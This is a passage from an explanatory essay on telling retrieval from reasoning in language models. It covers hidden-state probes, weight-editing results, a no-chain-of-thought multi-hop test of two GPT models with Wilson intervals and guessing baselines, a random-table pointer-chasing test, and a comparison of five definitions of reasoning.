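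Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether one fixed direction is enough, using a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction separated the maths problems from the factual questions with 99.75 percent accuracy and did as well as a classifier that used all 1,024 numbers in the hidden state.

Nabi then examined a version of the model that had been through reinforcement learning on maths problems. A newly calculated direction still sorted the questions almost perfectly, but its average cosine similarity with the old one was only 0.453, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in this space would typically score about 0.03, so the old and new directions were still related. But a researcher who kept using the old direction to identify reasoning would be measuring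 something different after training.

The more important result for the definition of reasoning came from a control classifier, which sorted the questions with 96 percent accuracy using only their words and no hidden states. Maths problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so a direction that separates them may largely represent the type of question. Nabi therefore calls the direction a separator of task groups and makes no claim about causes.

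Other studies also show that researchers may be able to read a property from a direction in a model's hidden states even when that direction has little to do with the computation. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that researchers could read a problem's difficulty from one such direction, but that pushing the states along it had no more effect than pushing them in a random direction. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, steering a model towards states associated with correct answers did not consistently improve results.

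A better test would keep the question the same and change how the model answers it. Researchers could train one copy of a model, but not another, on the answers to some new maths problems. The two copies should then differ along the direction on those problems if it tracks the process, but not if it tracks the type of question.

### How widely a mechanism is shared

If retrieval and reasoning have no sharp boundary, they might differ in degree, measured by how many different questions use the same mechanism. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) applies roughly this idea to the weights of OLMo 2 7B. The researchers split the weight matrices in three of the model's layers into components and estimated how much its average error on ordinary text would grow if each component changed. The estimate is high for components that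 many texts rely on and low for those used for only a few memorized passages. The researchers then removed the components with low estimates and tested the model again.

| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
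| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The result in the bottom row is partly due to the method, because Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by how well the edits suppressed recitation. They didn't choose layers to produce the order of the other tasks, and that order fits a gradual scale better than two separate kinds of process.

Surprisingly, arithmetic came closest to recitation here, though Ruis and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both used it as an example of reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same steps and correctly found 80 and 160, but the original model added the three numbers to get 260, while the edited one got 220. The edit damaged the final sum but not the plan, so one answer can combine widely shared mechanisms with narrow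 ones.

Merullo and colleagues say the model may have memorized its sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. If it calculates them, low sharing wouldn't mean retrieval. High sharing doesn't guarantee reasoning either, since a mechanism that ends sentences with full stops is useful in almost every text.

Using the same components across different programs is better evidence that a model has learned something general. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that coding models represent a program's function, language and strategy as components they can recombine. When researchers trained models on invented algorithms in Python only, the models could also use them in other programming languages, which memorized Python programs wouldn't explain.

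### Where the definitions draw the line

Most of the proposed definitions distinguish retrieval from reasoning, but each of these has a drawback. Buckner does not divide them into two kinds, because he treats inference as refined association.

| Definition | What it separates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Raschka | Answers with written steps from bare answers | A solution recited from memory counts as reasoning |
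| Nwadike and colleagues | Adaptive search from everything else | A derivation with a fixed number of steps doesn't count |
| Bottou | Combining knowledge for a new question from returning a stored answer | Nothing says how new the question must be |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Following a general formal rule from association | Right answers can't show which one a system used |
| Intermediate computation | Answers that depend on an intermediate result from answers that don't | Two recalled facts in a row can count as reasoning |

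The definition by intermediate computation distinguishes retrieving an answer from working it out, but the steps in working it out can themselves be retrievals, so retrieval and reasoning aren't mutually exclusive. A model that finds Stevie Wonder's mother by the computed route retrieves two facts, and working out the answer from them counts as one instance of reasoning. Anyone who finds this definition too broad can also require something more, such as a general rule or an adaptive search, but should state the added requirement, because a model could pass one test and fail the other.

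Whether a model is retrieving or reasoning also depends on which result someone asks for. To answer (7 − 4) × 7, the model has to get 3 before it can get 21, even if it has memorized both 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21. If the question is only 7 − 4, the same model may recall the answer without an intermediate step.

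## A worked assessment of two cases

Each hop in a multi-hop question is a retrieval, so to claim that a model reasoned through the question, we need evidence that it combined the results. In September 2026, a researcher wrote 24 prompts to test whether GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do this without writing out steps. One question came in four lengths.

### One question at four lengths

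The longest version has six hops. The model has to find the city where Albert Einstein was born, the longest river that flows through it, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, and the inventor that capital's international airport is named after. It then has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The shorter versions name the city, the river or the capital outright, and each saves one more hop than the last. The researcher kept the answers out of the published text so that future models wouldn't learn them in training.

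The prompt required each model to give its final answer as its first token. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 answers from each model. Outsiders cannot verify that count, but Astra's mistakes support it, since a model that had written out the steps would probably have got the longest version right.

| What the question names | Hops | Attempts per model | Astra: score and range | Sol: score and range |
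|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 6 | 20 | 20% (8–42) | 0% (0–16) |
| The city | 5 | 50 | 62% (48–74) | 4% (1–13) |
| The river | 4 | 50 | 70% (56–81) | 0% (0–7) |
| The capital | 3 | 20 | 100% (84–100) | 30% (15–52) |

The researcher gave no error ranges. The ranges in the table are 95 percent Wilson intervals, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples. The usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives a standard error of zero when every answer is right, so 20 successes in 20 attempts would imply that the model never fails. When all *n* answers are right, the lower end of the Wilson interval is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which is 84 percent for 20 attempts.

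The drop from 62 to 20 percent and the rise from 70 to 100 percent are both too large to be chance, but the difference between 62 and 70 percent could easily be.

Having to find the city first probably left Astra too little room for the other five steps. If each hop succeeded or failed independently, Astra's success rate at finding Einstein's birthplace would be 20 divided by 62, or about 32 percent, which is too low for a very well-known fact that Astra can surely recall. It would help to know how often Astra gets each hop right as a separate question. Yang and colleagues checked this in their own tests, but the researcher didn't report it for Astra.

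### What guessing would score

Although there are 118 elements, the answer is fairly easy to guess, because the atomic number has to be the length of a surname and most surnames have similar lengths. According to the Guild of One-Name Studies' *Micro scale*, about 19 percent of surnames in a British sample had five letters, 25 percent had six and 20 percent had seven. A model that always guessed six would therefore be right about a quarter of the time. The inventors in these questions may differ a little from the British public, but Astra's 20 percent on the longest version and Sol's 30 percent on the shortest are no better than guessing.

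Asking the same question again doesn't solve this problem. A model that makes the same guess every time will score either 0 or 100 percent on a single question, so Astra's 20 right answers about the capital aren't 20 separate successes. The error ranges cover how Astra would do if someone asked that question again, not how it would do on other capitals. Bowyer and colleagues similarly warn researchers not to treat related questions, such as several about one passage of text, as independent.

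The other prompts are somewhat reassuring, because Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24. One asked for a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used in a certain drink. Astra was right all 20 times and Sol never was. When the researcher replaced the drink's name with a description of a country's flag, which added two hops, Astra was still right every time and Sol was right once. However, both prompts are among the seven the researcher picked as the most instructive.

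A larger set of questions with varied answers would be more convincing. In tests on such a set before Astra's release, guessing scored below 5 percent. With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop ones. Every model tested scored at or near chance on the four-hop questions.

### Possible shortcuts

All four versions mention an inventor, an international airport and a national capital. Few capitals have an international airport named after an inventor (Rome, with its Leonardo da Vinci airport, is one), so a model could go straight from those words to a short list of inventors without working through the geography.

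A researcher could check for this as Yang and colleagues did, by asking about "the city where the person was born" and then just about "a national capital", to see whether Astra still answered correctly. The published results don't include this check. It matters because when Yang and colleagues examined an older set of multi-hop questions about celebrities, the first entity and the answer appeared together in a public collection of training text for 85 percent of them.

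A shortcut that used only the words common to all four versions should help about equally with each, so it can't explain the rise in scores from 20 to 100 percent.

A shortcut that starts from the river is harder to exclude. Only one capital on that river has an international airport named after someone known mainly as an inventor. A model could therefore find the inventor without working out which capital is farthest downstream, in which case the four-hop version would take only three hops.

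### What the scores leave open

To find out whether Astra used the capital as an intermediate result, OpenAI would have to patch in a hidden state for a different capital and see whether the answer changed to the predicted element. No one else can run this test, and without it, no one can tell whether Astra found the results in order, found several at once or skipped some. Liu and colleagues found that the hops don't always line up with successive layers in smaller models, so even a correct six-hop answer wouldn't show that Astra took six steps.

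Some of the low scores may be false failures, because an instruction to answer on the first token is quite artificial. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial test set-ups can cause such failures.

Astra probably combined several facts when the question named the city or the river. Its score on the longest version is not evidence that it can combine all six facts.

### Following four random tables

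A second test avoids most of these problems by putting made-up facts in the prompt. Anyone with access to a model can run it. The tester shuffles the letters A to J to make a table that sends each letter to exactly one letter, and repeats this until there are four tables:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | F | C | J | A | H | B | I | E | D | G |
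| Table 2 | D | H | A | J | B | G | E | C | F | I |
| Table 3 | H | E | I | B | J | C | A | G | D | F |
| Table 4 | C | J | F | H | A | I | D | B | G | E |

The prompt gives a starting letter, and the model must reply with only the letter that results from applying all four tables in order. Table 1 maps the starting letter C to J, table 2 maps J to I, table 3 maps I to D, and table 4 maps D to H, so the answer is H.

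There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to fill in one table, so the number of possible sets of four is:

(10!)⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶

With ten starting letters for each set, a list of all the answers would take about 6 × 10²⁷ bits. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each can hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If the tester generates new tables at random, stored answers can't explain a good score.

Skipping a table doesn't work either. Suppose a model doesn't use table 2. Without that table, J is equally likely to lead to any of the ten letters. Because tables 3 and 4 are one-to-one, every final answer is then equally likely too. The same holds for each of the other tables, so a model that skips any one of them scores 10 percent, the same as guessing.

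On 50 questions with new tables each time, guessing gets five right on average. The probability of getting 11 or more right by guessing is:

Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 11 to 50, ≈ 0.0094

A model that guesses has just under a 1 percent chance of scoring 11 or more and about a 2.5 percent chance of scoring 10 or more, so 11 is the lowest score that meets a 1 percent threshold. Meeting the threshold shows only that the model isn't guessing. A model that reliably follows the tables should score close to 50.

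### Changing an entry

The tester can then change an entry on the path and predict the new answer. Suppose the tester changes table 2 so that J leads to H instead of I. B used to lead to H, so B must now lead to I to keep the table one-to-one. The path becomes C, J, H, G, D, and the model should answer D.

As a control, the tester can start again from the original tables and swap the table 2 entries for A and F, neither of which is on the path. The answer should still be H. Only four of the 40 entries affect the answer to any one question, and the model can't identify those four without working out where C leads.

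Computer scientists call this kind of problem pointer chasing. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (2025) gives an example in which tables don't have to be one-to-one, and one change to the first entry sends the path through different entries to the same final value. This can't happen with one-to-one tables, because they never send two different letters to the same letter.

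Changing a table entry alters the question, not a hidden state, so it can't replace patching. But a model that responds correctly to J's new entry must have somehow connected C with J.

But the model may not have taken the four steps in order. It could merge the tables in pairs, as a network could with the shuffled cups. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) describes a transformer that does this. Here the merged tables would show that C leads to I and I leads to H, which is enough to answer the question. The merged tables would still be intermediate results, and the answer would depend on them.

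Models already do well on similar tasks. In the tests before Astra's release, Claude Opus 4.5 received tables of real facts, such as prizewinners by year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, it followed two or three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75 percent of the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored 100 percent on 1,000 questions in a test called n-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops and no reasoning tokens. GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent. The results don't include a test with changed entries, which would show whether the answers changed as predicted.

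Astra can follow ten lookups when the prompt supplies the facts but usually fails at six when it has to recall them from its weights, so the number of lookups can't be the only difficulty. One likely reason for the difference is that attention can read the prompt at every layer, while a fact in the weights is available only at the layers that store it, though looping would relax this limit.

### Five cases under five definitions

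The table at the end compares these two cases with three others under five definitions. "Written steps" is Zhou's definition, "adaptive search" is that of Nwadike and colleagues, "new combination" is Bottou's, and "general rule" is Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's. The row for the random tables assumes a model that gets nearly every question right and passes the test with changed entries.

Neither the Astra question nor the random tables require adaptive search, because the prompt fixes the number of lookups. A tester can change this by asking how many times the model must apply table 1 to get from one letter to another. Reaching G from C takes two lookups and reaching F takes six, so the model has to check each result to know when to stop. The two letters must be on the same loop, since E leads only to H and back.

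A proof recited from memory looks the same on the page as one worked out step by step. To tell them apart, a researcher can change the problem so that one step no longer works. The standard proof that √2 is irrational assumes that √2 = *a*/*b* in lowest terms. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a* is even and equals 2*c*. This gives *b*² = 2*c*², so *b* is even too, which contradicts the assumption. For √4, the same steps lead only to *b*² = *c*², which doesn't make *b* even. A model that writes "so *b* is even" anyway is reciting, at least at that step.

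The last row is for a chain of thought that has no effect on the answer, such as a post-hoc explanation.

| Case | Written steps | Adaptive search | New combination | General rule | Intermediate computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's multi-hop answers | Not reasoning: Astra wrote no steps | Not reasoning: the question fixes the steps | Undecided: the question is new, but a shortcut may have replaced some hops | Undecided: associations could link the facts | Undecided: Astra probably combined facts, but outsiders can't change its hidden states |
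| Four random tables | Not reasoning: the model writes only the answer | Not reasoning: there are always four lookups | Reasoning: the model applies a learned skill to new tables | Undecided: right answers can't show which rule the model contains | Reasoning: no model could store the answers, and skipping a table is no better than guessing |
| Lookup table | Not reasoning: it gives only the answer | Not reasoning: it makes one lookup and stops | Not reasoning: it returns a stored answer | Not reasoning: each entry covers one question | Not reasoning: it works out nothing between question and answer |
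| Proof recited from memory | Reasoning: the steps come before the conclusion | Not reasoning: the model reproduces memorized text | Not reasoning: the model stored the whole proof | Not reasoning: the model recalls each line without deriving it | Not reasoning: changing a step doesn't change the conclusion as the proof requires |
| Chain of thought that the answer ignores | Reasoning: the steps come before the answer | Not reasoning: the answer didn't come from the written search | Undecided: hidden states may have combined facts | Undecided: hidden states may have followed a rule | Undecided: the text made no difference, but hidden states may have |
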